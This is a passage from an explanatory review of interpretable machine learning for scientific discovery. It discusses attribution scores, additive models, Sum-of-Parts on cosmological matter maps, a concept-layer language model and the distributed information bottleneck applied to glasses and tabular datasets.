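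Surprisingly, the controllers reduced drag more when they were trained to target something other than drag. Beneitez and colleagues suggest that this is because each controller sees only part of the flow, and that the SHAP values are a more helpful training signal than drag. If so, the result shows that the scores contain useful information, but not that the marked regions cause the drag. The improvement probably doesn't come from simply damping the most energetic fluid, because the streak target, which penalizes most of the velocity fluctuations, did worst.

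Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026), in *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, investigated what the marked regions have in common. They calculated how surprising each change in velocity was:

surprisal = −log f(Y | X)

Here X is the velocity at one point, Y is the velocity a moment later at a point slightly downstream, and f is the probability of Y given X. The calculation uses the simulated flow, not the forecasting network.

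Many of the marked regions overlapped with traditional structures. Outside those structures, the researchers compared points near the wall that had similar energy and were at similar distances from it. In a slower flow, points with surprising changes were about 11 times as likely to be marked as points with unsurprising changes. In a faster flow, they were 5 times as likely. Inside the structures, the ratio was only about 1.3. Surprising changes also seemed to concentrate at the boundaries between fast and slow fluid, but the excess was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers compared these boundaries with equally energetic ones elsewhere. These results are associations, and the researchers note that they would need to disturb the flow itself to establish causal influence.

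### What the successes share

Having few features helped with the knots, but it is not a general requirement, since the simulated flows have more than 20 million grid points. In every case, each input had a fixed meaning, and the researchers combined scores from thousands of examples before drawing conclusions, rather than showing a few attractive maps. Combining scores also helps with the instability between training runs, which the knot group checked by retraining its networks ten times and the DNA group by retraining five times.

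The networks also had plentiful data and a strong signal. Davies, Veličković and colleagues could compute the invariants of millions of knots, and they say their approach requires the ability to generate large datasets. The flow networks had forecast errors of around 1%. A scientist with a few hundred noisy measurements would have much less reason to expect that a network had learned the right relationship.

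Most importantly, researchers could test the suggestion with reasonable effort and without relying on the network. One counterexample was enough to refute the first knot conjecture, and changing two letters of DNA can show whether a motif matters. In fields such as epidemiology or astronomy, an equally decisive test may be impossible.

In all these cases, the scores only showed the researchers where to look. The researchers then worked out the relationship by plotting data, experimenting on the network or writing a proof. Oh and Jin observe that a scientist would not normally publish a claim about mechanism based on an attribution alone, and these groups instead used attribution to find "how-possibly" claims to test.

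### Why no success rate follows

Because researchers seldom report failures, it is hard to tell from the published record whether five discoveries came from ten attempts or a thousand. The knot paper is unusual in describing its failed conjecture. Many suggestions from attribution also remain untested. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025) used ChromBPNet to propose which proteins act on certain stretches of DNA and states that these proposals need experimental validation. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) describes 1,015 ChromBPNet models covering 203 human cell types, which can generate far more hypotheses than any laboratory could test one by one.

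The cases also do not show that attribution was necessary. A mathematician who had thought of the natural slope could have found its relation to the signature with a simple plot. Avsec and colleagues argue that traditional methods would have had difficulty finding the Nanog spacing. This is plausible, but nobody ran a fair comparison of the two approaches beforehand.

A laboratory could estimate a success rate by fixing its list of predictions in advance, testing randomly chosen high-scoring and low-scoring features, and publishing every result. The low-scoring features would be essential because in a region where almost any edit disrupts binding, even random scores would appear to succeed.

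## Models built as sums of readable parts

A scientist who wants more than a hint from attribution can train a model with built-in interpretability, whose parts people can read. Linear models are the simplest example, and more flexible models add up curves, surfaces or the outputs of whole networks.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for this approach is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper mainly covers medicine and criminal justice, but much of its argument applies to science too.

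Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. This is a good argument against simplified copies of a network, but it is weaker against attribution, because a score can be exactly right about one thing, such as the slope at a point, without reproducing the whole model.

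Rudin's other objection, that a correct explanation can still leave out how the model uses the information, does apply to attribution. In her example, an image network's evidence map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data have naturally meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and correcting the data led to much larger improvements.

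Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and more expert knowledge to build. Scientists may also hope that a black box will find patterns nobody suspected. She replies that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if the researcher can make it flexible enough. How often an interpretable model can do this depends largely on interactions among the input variables.

### One curve per feature

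An additive model has the form

prediction = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on one feature. Statisticians have fitted such models since the 1980s, usually with smooth curves. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced each curve with a small neural network that receives only its own feature. Training adjusts all the small networks together.

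A reader can then plot every curve. Agarwal's group shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, which makes its height at any value the feature's contribution relative to the average. Adding the heights for an input's feature values gives the prediction, so the plots describe the model exactly. The group also overlays the curves from several trained models and shades the regions with plenty of data, to show where the models disagree and where they had little training data.

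In a model of Californian house prices, the predicted price rises roughly linearly with the area's median income, while the curve for longitude jumps around San Francisco and Los Angeles. These curves show the direction, range and shape of each effect, which a list of importance scores would leave out.

The model adds the same amount for every house at San Francisco's longitude, including houses in the countryside far to the north. The latitude curve can correct this only by changing the predicted price of every house at those northern latitudes. The model cannot represent "near San Francisco" because that is an interaction between longitude and latitude.

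This probably explains part of the additive model's error on the housing data, which was 0.562. The error was 0.492 for an unrestricted deep network and 0.728 for linear regression. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model scored 0.830 and the deep network 0.832, where 1 is perfect. Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore holds well for the hospital data but less well for the housing data.

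### When an interaction has no term

The function f = 3·x1 + x1·x2 from the first examples shows what an additive model does with an interaction. If the two features vary independently and both average 1, the best additive model is

4·x1 + x2 − 1

and the part it misses is (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1). According to the curve for x2, each extra unit of x2 adds one unit to the output. That is correct on average, but when x1 is 0, x2 has no effect at all, and when x1 is 3, each unit of x2 adds three. For the XOR of two independent coin flips, both curves are flat and the model always predicts ½. The plots still describe the model exactly, but the model has missed the relationship.

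With correlated features, the curves can absorb part of the interaction. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the example

min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2

where the features have a correlation of 0.9. Raising the smaller feature by one unit raises the output by 0.9, as long as it remains the smaller one. Raising the larger feature lowers the output by 0.1. Each feature is the smaller one half of the time, so the best straight lines for an additive model have a slope of +0.4, which is wrong in both situations. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on such data with a penalty that discourages correlated curves. The penalty reduced the correlation, but the curves still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, and it remained hard to say what either feature contributed.

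The obvious remedy is to add a surface for each pair of features:

prediction = b + (one curve per feature) + (one surface per pair)

In a comparison by Murphy and Bassett, adding pairs roughly halved the error on a dataset of bicycle rentals. To keep the number of surfaces manageable, software usually fits the curves first and then adds only the pairs that reduce the remaining error most.

Including pairs also makes the parts ambiguous, because a surface can absorb some or all of a curve. A common convention requires every part to average zero over each of its features. For the function f above, this gives a constant of 4, the curves 4·(x1 − 1) and x2 − 1, and the surface (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1). The parts are then unique, but they depend on the averages in the data, much as an attribution depends on its baseline.

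The convention does not help when one feature can replace another. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the target depends on X5, and X5 is the square of X3 plus a little noise. An additive model that used X5 had a test error of 0.528, and one that used X3 instead had an error of 0.539. The noise in the target was 0.5, so a scientist could easily accept either model. The second model has a smooth, readable curve for X3, which does not appear in the formula for the target. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts a collection of good models rather than just one.

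Some scientific relationships cannot be written even as a sum of curves and pairwise surfaces. The natural slope of a knot, for example, combines three features in a single term. *Discovering interpretable elastoplasticity models* (2023), which concerns materials that deform permanently, notes more generally that an additive network is less expressive than a fully connected one when the true function needs terms that the separate curves do not provide.

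Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are a more flexible design that feeds sums of curves into further curves. Each curve is easy to plot, but a reader still has to interpret how the curves combine. For example, such a network can represent x1·x2 as a difference of two squares, so a reader might find two parabolas where the real system multiplies. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that these networks often train unstably and do worse than ordinary networks as the model or the number of features grows.

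### The error of per-feature scores

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses larger parts, each a group of features from which an ordinary deep network makes a prediction. A theorem about models that give every feature its own contribution motivates this design.

The theorem is about features that are either 0 or 1 and a target that is the sum of two overlapping products. The smallest example is

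p = x1·x2 + x2·x3

which equals 2 at (1, 1, 1). Suppose that each feature gets a score for its contribution to this value. Ideally, the scores of any set of features would add up to the value of p when those features are 1 and the others are 0. The difference is called the insertion error of that set. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 are right for six of the eight possible sets. But x2 alone should give 0 and all three features together should give 2, so the total error is 2. No other scores have a smaller total.

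You and colleagues prove a lower bound on this total for larger sums of the same kind and compute it for up to 20 features. The curve they fit to the results eventually rises by about 22% with each added feature. They also consider the reverse test, which removes features from a single product of all of them. The smallest possible total for this test nearly doubles with each added feature, from 1 for two features to 184,755 for 20. They conjecture that both totals grow exponentially, and conclude that per-feature models are fundamentally unable to represent data with many features.

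That conclusion is too strong. The error is a total over all possible sets of features, and the number of sets also doubles with each added feature, so the total grows mainly because there are more sets to add up. The average error per set is about 0.18 for the product of 20 features, compared with 0.31 for a product of four.

The theorem also limits how well the scores can describe the effect of removing features, but this does not always limit the model's accuracy. In an additive model the two are closely linked, because setting a feature to 0 removes only that feature's contribution. But You and colleagues also let each feature's weight depend on the whole input, and such a model can predict perfectly even if its scores misstate the effect of removing features. They describe the features as correlated, but the theorem does not involve the distribution of the data. Per-feature scores fail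 here because the features interact.

Scoring groups of features solves the problem in this example. The groups {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} each get a score of 1, and a group counts only when all its features are present. The scores are then right for all eight sets. You et al. prove that for any polynomial, one group per term is enough for zero error (terms that use the same features can share a group). The proof gives each group the value of its term.

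This result does not limit the size of the groups. For a product of 20 features, the only group contains all 20, and its score is the prediction itself. The error is zero, but the score shows nothing about how the features combine.

### How Sum-of-Parts makes a prediction

Sum-of-Parts starts with a network that someone has already trained, called the backbone, and leaves it unchanged. For each input, it works as follows:

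1. An attention module, a small network that learns which parts of an input matter to each other, proposes up to 20 groups. Each group contains the 20% of features with the highest attention scores, and groups can overlap.
2. The backbone makes a separate prediction from each group, with all other features set to zero.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight. The weights add up to 1, and many of them are exactly zero. The final prediction is the weighted sum of the groups' predictions.

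If two groups have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the backbone predicts 10 and 20 from them, the final prediction is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Training uses only the correct answers, so nobody has to mark useful groups in advance.

You et al. tested the method on photographs and simulated maps of cosmic matter. For comparison, they built similar models from post-hoc methods by giving the backbone only the 20% of features that each method scored highest.

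| Model | Photographs, error rate | Matter maps, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone with the whole input | 9.7% | 0.009 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 |
| Top features by SHAP | 30.6% | 0.028 |
| Top features by LIME | 32.7% | 0.049 |
| Top features by integrated gradients | 58.1% | 0.042 |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the methods that restrict the backbone in this way, but its error was almost three times the backbone's on both tasks. That is a large loss of accuracy for a scientist who chose a deep network because it predicts well.

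The comparison with SHAP also favours Sum-of-Parts, which can combine several groups while each post-hoc method gets only one. Using more than five groups brought little improvement on photographs, but using two instead of five raised the error rate by 6 percentage points to roughly 33%, slightly worse than SHAP with one group. Much of the advantage of Sum-of-Parts therefore seems to come from seeing more of the image.

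### Voids and clusters in maps of cosmic matter

Cosmologists want to use matter maps to infer two numbers: Ωm, the average density of matter in the universe, and σ8, which describes how unevenly that matter is distributed. Gravity bends light, so matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' apparent shapes, and astronomers can use many such distortions to map where the matter is. Deep networks trained on simulated maps infer the two numbers well, but cosmologists do not fully understand how.

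You et al. compared the groups with two known kinds of structure, voids (large regions of below-average density) and clusters (small, very dense spots). Groups that matched voids had an average weight of 50.7% in predictions of Ωm and 41.5% in predictions of σ8. For clusters, the figures were 34.0% and 28.5%. Many voids had a weight of 100%, so the whole prediction came from one group, while most clusters shared the weight with other groups.

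The labels are loose, however. In the measure of how well the parts match cosmic structures, a part counts as a void if more than 60% of its pixels are below average density and its total is also below average. It counts as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are more than three standard deviations above average. A part covers about 870 pixels of the map, so 14 very dense pixels are enough to make it a cluster, whatever the other 856 contain. Voids are also much larger than clusters, which makes it easier for a part to consist mostly of void. You et al. ask whether it is surprising that voids do better. Weights for randomly chosen parts of the same size would help answer this.

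They present the result on voids as consistent with earlier work. In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) had applied seven post-hoc methods to a similar network. The methods produced maps that looked very different from one another, so the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers and recalculated the maps. If a method explains what a network has learned, its map should change when the weights are randomized. The old and new maps from deep Taylor decomposition had a correlation of 0.88. Only gradients and gradient × input clearly passed the test.

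On maps without noise, these two methods assigned 86% and 83% of the total attribution (the sum of the squared scores) to regions of below-average density. When Zorrilla Matilla's group added the noise that comes from the varied natural shapes of galaxies, the shares fell to 13% and 2%, and the densest regions became the most important. You et al. leave noisy maps to later work, so their finding may not hold for real observations. The agreement between the two studies on noiseless maps is encouraging but not fully independent, because You et al.'s backbone uses the network design from the earlier study.

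Neither study explains how the density in a void determines Ωm. In *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018) got closer to such an explanation. They found that their network used the gradients around peaks in the maps, and turned this into a simple statistic that counts peaks by steepness instead of height. A cosmologist can calculate this statistic without a network and understand what it measures, which is more useful than knowing that the peaks received a large weight.

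### What remains opaque inside a group

In Sum-of-Parts, the weighted predictions of the groups add up exactly to the final prediction by definition. You et al. call the explanation faithful by construction, and by this measure it is. But the explanation is faithful to the new, less accurate model, and it does not explain how the backbone handles a whole image.

Within each group, the backbone is still opaque. It maps hundreds of pixels to a number, and the explanation does not show how those pixels interact, whereas the curves of an additive model fully describe the model. Rudin's objection to the husky and flute maps applies here too.

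The attention modules are also hard to read. They use the whole input to choose the groups and weights, so a pixel outside every selected group can still affect the prediction. The outline of a group could even reveal the answer regardless of the pixels inside it. To test this, You and colleagues trained other models to name the object in a photograph from the outlines of the groups alone. One of these models was right 0.10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but a simple linear model reported in the appendix was right 2.62% of the time. That is well above chance, so the groups do leak a little information about the answer, although You and colleagues concluded that they do not.

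Setting 80% of the input to zero also brings back the problem of unnatural inputs. You et al. argue that the network they used for photographs tolerates missing patches well, and that zeros are less unnatural in a matter map than in a photograph. The second point is plausible because zero stands for average density in these maps. But no real map has exactly average density over 80% of its area, and they report no direct test of how the zeros affect the cosmology network.

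Finally, Sum-of-Parts produces different groups for each map, whereas a neural additive model has one set of curves for all cases. To say anything general, You and colleagues had to sort the groups into voids and clusters, categories that cosmologists already had. In a field without such categories, researchers would have to interpret thousands of separate groups.

They also tested whether people could use the explanations. Online workers saw a photograph with the groups for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Three people judged each of the 100 photographs. Sum-of-Parts was among the better methods, but the uncertainties were too large to tell which method was best.

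### Built-in interpretability in large models

In 2026, researchers applied the same idea to much larger networks. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that before a model produces an output, its computation should pass through checkpoints that people can understand and change. Gao and colleagues similarly count a part as built-in only if the model uses it to compute the output, so that changing the part directly changes the result.

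The largest test so far is a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, placed a layer of named concepts just before the model's output. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum:

score = (contribution of each concept) + (unexplained remainder)

To train this layer, the group built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer imposed a small performance penalty that did not grow with the model. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results are much better evidence for Rudin's view of the accuracy trade-off than those of Sum-of-Parts.

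The design also deals with unnatural inputs. During training, the model learns to fill in words that a special mask has replaced. An analyst can therefore mask a word later to measure its influence without creating an input unlike those used in training. Scientists could train networks on measurements in the same way, by hiding random features.

Madsen and colleagues state that their model is only partly transparent. A reader can see how much the concept "sports" contributed to a word, but the large network that computes how strongly the concept is present remains a black box. A concept can also carry information beyond what its name describes. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, so the label is misleading even though the variable's contribution to the output is exact.

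For scientific data, the main difficulty is choosing the concepts in the library. People can name the topics of a text, and software can then label a trillion tokens with them. But a scientist studying a glass or a protein often does not know which concepts matter, and may have trained the network to find out. The model has a separate channel for whatever the named concepts miss, but an unknown variable in that channel has no name or description.

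## Limiting the information taken from each feature

The models in the previous section are interpretable because they either restrict how features combine or route predictions through named concepts. Murphy and Bassett's distributed information bottleneck lets a network combine features in any way, but penalizes the information it takes from each feature before combining them. The method doesn't require a list of concepts, and it shows scientists which measurements the network uses at each level of detail.

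### Entropy, mutual information and the bit

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log2 p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values, p(x) is the probability of each, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify its value. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely a surprise.

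Mutual information is the reduction in one variable's entropy that comes from knowing another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it detects any kind of dependence, not just straight-line relationships. For two independent fair coins, X1 and X2, the logical rules from earlier give these values in bits:

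| Outcome Y | Entropy of Y | Information from X1 alone | Information from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 OR X2 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| X1 AND X2 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| X1 XOR X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### One bottleneck for the whole input

The ordinary information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, compresses the input X into a message U and predicts the outcome Y from the message alone. Training minimizes

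β · I(U; X) − I(U; Y)

The first term imposes a penalty of β for every bit the message contains about the input, and the second rewards every bit it contains about the outcome. When β is near zero, the message can include everything, and when β is high enough, it is best to send nothing.

This message does not show which features its information came from. If the outcome is the XOR of two coins, an encoder that receives both coins can compute the XOR and send only the result. The message then contains one bit, which belongs to neither coin. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) splits a message's information into a part about the label and a part about the variation that remains within each label. This separates relevant from leftover information, but it does not separate one feature from another.

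The ordinary bottleneck also gives a poor series of approximations when the input determines the outcome exactly. Sending k bits of the answer then improves the objective by k and adds a penalty of β·k, so it is best to send the whole answer when β is below 1 and nothing when β is above 1. In their 2022 preprint, Murphy and Bassett demonstrated this with seven black-and-white pictures, including stripes, a checkerboard and a circle, in which the network had to predict the colour at a given position. The ordinary bottleneck produced nearly identical curves for all seven.

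### One bottleneck for each feature

Information theorists had already studied a distributed version of the problem for other purposes. Suppose several video cameras film the same event, and each has to compress its recording without knowing what the others have recorded. The task is to divide a limited amount of transmission among them. Murphy and Bassett treat each feature as a camera and minimize

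β · [ I(U1; X1) + … + I(Ud; Xd) ] − I(U; Y)

where Ui is the message about feature i and U is all the messages together. No encoder can now work out the XOR, because each receives only one coin. Both coins have to go through in full, so the network pays for two bits to learn one bit about the outcome, which is worthwhile only if β is below ½. A checkerboard is the XOR of a horizontal and a vertical position, and in the 2022 experiment the network did stop using both at β = ½.

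In practice the method works as follows:

1. For each feature, a small encoder network turns the value xi into a bell curve, whose centre and width depend on xi, and draws a random message ui from it. The more two values' curves overlap, the harder it is to tell the values apart from the message.
2. A second network receives all the messages and predicts the outcome. It can be of any type and size.
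3. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the prediction error plus β times the charge for the messages.
4. The price β starts near zero and rises gradually until no information gets through.

One training run therefore produces a series of models, from full detail to none, and a reader can start with the least detailed and work up. Murphy and Bassett, in *Where is the information in data?*, call this series a "soft on-ramp" to understanding the relationship.

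Mutual information is hard to calculate from data, so training uses substitutes. The charge for feature i is the average of

KL( p(ui|xi) ‖ r(ui) )

where p(ui|xi) is the bell curve for the value xi, r is a standard bell curve with centre 0 and width 1, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second. If every value of the feature gets the curve r, the charge is zero and the message is pure noise. For the reward, training uses the average log-probability that the second network gives to the correct outcome.

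*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) gives the exact error from each substitute. The average information penalty equals the true information plus the divergence between r and the overall distribution of messages. The average prediction error equals H(Y|U) plus the average divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. Since a divergence is never negative, training overstates the information the network takes in and understates how well its messages could predict Y. Suppose an encoder represents heads by a bell curve centred at 0.87 and tails by one centred at −0.87, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is 1 bit, but the message conveys only about 0.85 bits about the coin.

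The gap can be large, so in their later work Murphy and Bassett use the penalty only in the loss. They measure each feature's information by repeatedly calculating lower and upper bounds during training, which are typically about 0.01 bits apart. The bounds can be this close because each message contains so little information, usually under two bits.

### Reading the bits taken from a feature

The number of bits taken from each feature, called the allocation, measures how much information the network received but not which values it can distinguish, because the same number of bits can separate values in very different ways. For example, a feature might have four equally likely values, a, b, c and d. The overlap between the message distributions for two values ranges from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (never distinguishable).

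| What the encoder sends | Bits | Overlap of a and b | Overlap of a and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only whether the value is in {a, b} or {c, d} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The exact value half of the time, otherwise a blank | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both middle rows transmit one bit, but one transmits the answer to a yes-or-no question and the other blurs all the values equally. Murphy and Bassett show the difference with a distinguishability matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every value of the feature. Each cell shows how well the network can distinguish that pair of values. In data on bicycle rentals, the matrix for the day of the week showed that the network distinguished weekends from weekdays most clearly and other pairs of days to varying degrees.

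The rentals are also a good example of the whole series. The dataset has 12 features describing the date, time and weather, and Murphy and Bassett looked at what the network distinguished as its total information grew:

| Total information | Main distinctions |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day; roughly, hot from cold |
| 4 bits | Also morning from evening commuting, and working days from other days |
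| 8 to 16 bits | Nearly every hour of the day, finer steps of temperature, and winter from the warmer seasons |

Using four bits of information from the features, the network predicted about as well as an additive model with full access to them. The table reads like a sensible account of why people rent bicycles, and it comes close to the successive approximation that Murphy and Bassett set as their standard. But it doesn't show whether rentals rise or fall. Readers can fill that in from common knowledge, which they lack for most scientific data.

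### A circuit with ten inputs

To test whether the method finds the right features, Murphy and Bassett used a randomly generated logic circuit, in which AND, OR and XOR gates connect ten binary inputs to one binary output. All 1,024 combinations of input values were equally likely, so they could calculate exactly how much information each of the 1,024 subsets of inputs contains about the output. The bottleneck needed only one training run, which took about half an hour on one graphics card.

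The most informative input was X3, which passes through the fewest gates on its way to the output. The best pair was X3 and X10. Inputs with identical roles in the circuit, such as X1 and X2, received nearly identical allocations. The 2022 preprint reports that every subset the network used was the most informative of its size. Murphy and Bassett (2024) report more cautiously, in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, that the method found a majority of the best subsets. That is a good result for a single run, but a scientist with a hundred features could not check which of the subsets were not the most informative of their size.

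The 2024 paper also compares the method with Shapley values on six smaller circuits, and the two ranked the inputs in the same order every time. The bottleneck's only addition was a curve showing how predictive information grows as more bits come in. In a circuit made only of XOR gates, for example, the three inputs had equal Shapley values, which could also be true of many other rules. The curve stayed close to zero until the network had taken a lot of information from all three inputs, which shows that they are useful only together. In another circuit, the curve rose as soon as information about one input came in, so that input was useful alone.

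The bottleneck starts with all the features and gradually increases the penalty for using information from them, so it also avoids the trouble that searches testing one feature at a time have with the XOR of three coins.

### A glass about to rearrange

The main scientific test involves a glass, a solid whose particles are packed without a regular pattern. When a glass is slowly deformed, little changes for a while, and then a small group of particles suddenly shifts. Physicists have long wanted to know which features of the packing show where the next shift will start.

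Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015), in *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, had approached a related question with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups. They described each particle's surroundings in a simulated three-dimensional liquid by 166 numbers, mostly densities at various distances and angles between neighbours. The classifier separated particles about to rearrange from those that had stayed put for a long time. They called a particle's signed distance from the boundary its softness, which was positive for 90% of the particles about to rearrange.

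The group then looked for the most important inputs by retraining the classifier on fewer of them and by examining its weights. In both tests, the density of the nearest shell of neighbours mattered most. With only two densities, one for each type of particle, the classifier was still right 77% of the time. Particles with more neighbours in this shell were more stable, which agrees with the older idea that neighbours form a cage around a particle.

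Such tests take a lot of work, and the weights can mislead. According to Murphy and Bassett, Schoenholz's group trained millions of classifiers on different subsets of the densities. *Machine Learning Characterization of Structural Defects in Amorphous Packings* (2018) warns that weights are probably not the best measure of importance when features vary together. Its alternative was to eliminate features one at a time, and the classifier's score hardly changed for many steps.

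Murphy and Bassett used simulations of a flat, two-dimensional glass made of 10,000 small and large particles. Each rearrangement supplied two examples, the neighbourhood of the particle where it started and a random neighbourhood from elsewhere in the same glass, so guessing would be right half of the time. They described each neighbourhood by 100 densities, 50 for small particles and 50 for large ones, in rings at increasing distances from the centre. The simulations provided 7,255 rearrangements in gradually cooled glass and 10,178 in rapidly cooled glass, and a tenth of the examples were used for testing.

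| Total information from the 100 densities | Accuracy, gradual cooling | Accuracy, rapid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| 20 bits | 91.3% | 85.4% |

Beyond about 20 bits, the network was about as accurate as a support vector machine given all 100 densities in full. A yes-or-no question needs this many bits because each encoder has to compress its density without knowing the others, so it must send details that turn out to be irrelevant in many neighbourhoods. An accuracy of 91.3% corresponds to at least 0.57 bits about the outcome, so most of the 20 bits provide context.

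The distinguishability matrices show what some of those bits were. For the gradually cooled glass, the first bit came mostly from two densities, one for each type of particle, in the sparse rings nearest the centre. The encoders had learned a threshold for each density. Values below the threshold were indistinguishable from one another but partly distinguishable from values above it. In the 20-bit model of the rapidly cooled glass, the encoder for one crowded ring in effect counted the small particles in it. A list of 100 importance scores would not contain these specific, checkable findings.

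In the 2022 experiments, a network with almost no penalty on the information it took from the densities made very few errors on its training examples but many on new ones. Increasing the penalty reduced this overfitting, because details peculiar to the training examples no longer improved the fit enough to offset it. The most detailed model in the series is therefore not necessarily the one that best describes nature.

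### Peaks or troughs

Physicists describe the average packing of a glass by its radial distribution function, the density of particles at each distance from a central particle. It has peaks where shells of neighbours usually sit and troughs in the gaps between them. Schoenholz and colleagues had found that densities at the first peaks mattered most. In their 2022 preprint, Murphy and Bassett reported the opposite for their glass. Their network could be right more than 80% of the time using a handful of densities in the troughs. For gradually cooled glass, a single density in the first trough gave nearly 85% accuracy.

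The pattern in the 2024 paper is more mixed. The most useful bits still came from sparse rings close to the centre, but further out the network often used crowded rings for the small particles and sparse rings for the large ones. *Machine learning determination of atomic dynamics at grain boundaries* (2018) summarizes the earlier finding as the number of neighbours at the first peak and the first valley, so that finding was not entirely about peaks either.

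The two results also concern different materials, a warm three-dimensional liquid and a cold two-dimensional glass under strain. Murphy and Bassett trained a support vector machine on their own glass and estimated Shapley values for an ordinary network. Both methods gave broadly the same most important rings as the bottleneck. This suggests that much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from the material, not from any advantage of the new method. The material clearly matters in other cases too. At grain boundaries, where two crystals meet, removing all the purely radial densities lowered the older classifier's accuracy only slightly, to 77%.

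The penalty on each bit might itself favour troughs. A ring that is nearly always empty has low entropy, so the network needs few bits to capture almost everything about it. The density of a crowded ring varies in every neighbourhood and takes more bits to describe. A trough could therefore come first in the series even if a peak contained more information about the outcome. Murphy and Bassett do not test this.

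A second experiment on the rapidly cooled glass gives better evidence for the troughs. The network received the position and type of each of the 50 nearest particles instead of densities in rings. One shared encoder compressed each particle separately, and a transformer, a network that can relate the particles to one another, made the prediction. With 66 bits in total, the network took the most information from particles in the first troughs. It took almost none about a particle's direction from the centre, although the input did not group particles into rings. Two different descriptions of the same glass led to similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that the choice of rings produced the result.

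### Accuracy on tables of data

A network should keep most of its accuracy if we limit the information it takes from each feature instead of the interactions between features. Murphy and Bassett compared several models on five datasets: bicycle rentals, wine ratings, two sets of hospital records (MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III) and Microsoft's search-ranking data. Lower errors are better, and the hospital scores range from 50 for guessing to 100.

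| Model | Bicycles, error | Wine, error | MIMIC-II, score | MIMIC-III, score | Microsoft, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 0.591 |
| Additive model with pairs | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 0.562 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 0.567 |
| Unrestricted model | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 0.557 |
| Distributed bottleneck | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 0.579 |

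On the bicycle data, the bottleneck's error was well under half that of the additive model and close to that of the unrestricted one. Its lead was small on the wine data, and on MIMIC-II it was smaller than the uncertainty of about 1 point. The bottleneck did worse than even the simplest additive model on MIMIC-III, and worse than the additive model with pairs on the Microsoft data.

Murphy and Bassett call the performance on these datasets "middling" and note that with almost no penalty on information, the method could in theory match any black box. The losses may therefore come from the particular network they used. Their table doesn't include the same network without bottlenecks, a comparison that would have settled the question. A scientist who tries the method should also train an unrestricted model to measure how much accuracy is lost to the bottlenecks.

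LassoNet is the method in the table most similar to the bottleneck, because it also produces a series of models. It penalizes a network for each feature used and raises the penalty until the features drop out one by one. Each model therefore includes a feature entirely or not at all, and on the bicycle data LassoNet became accurate only after including several features. The bottleneck got most of its accuracy from a few bits of information, mainly about the hour. This advantage depends on the data. For measurements of 77 proteins in mice, the bottleneck needed information from many features at once, so even the coarse models were complicated.

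### Which information, but not how the network uses it

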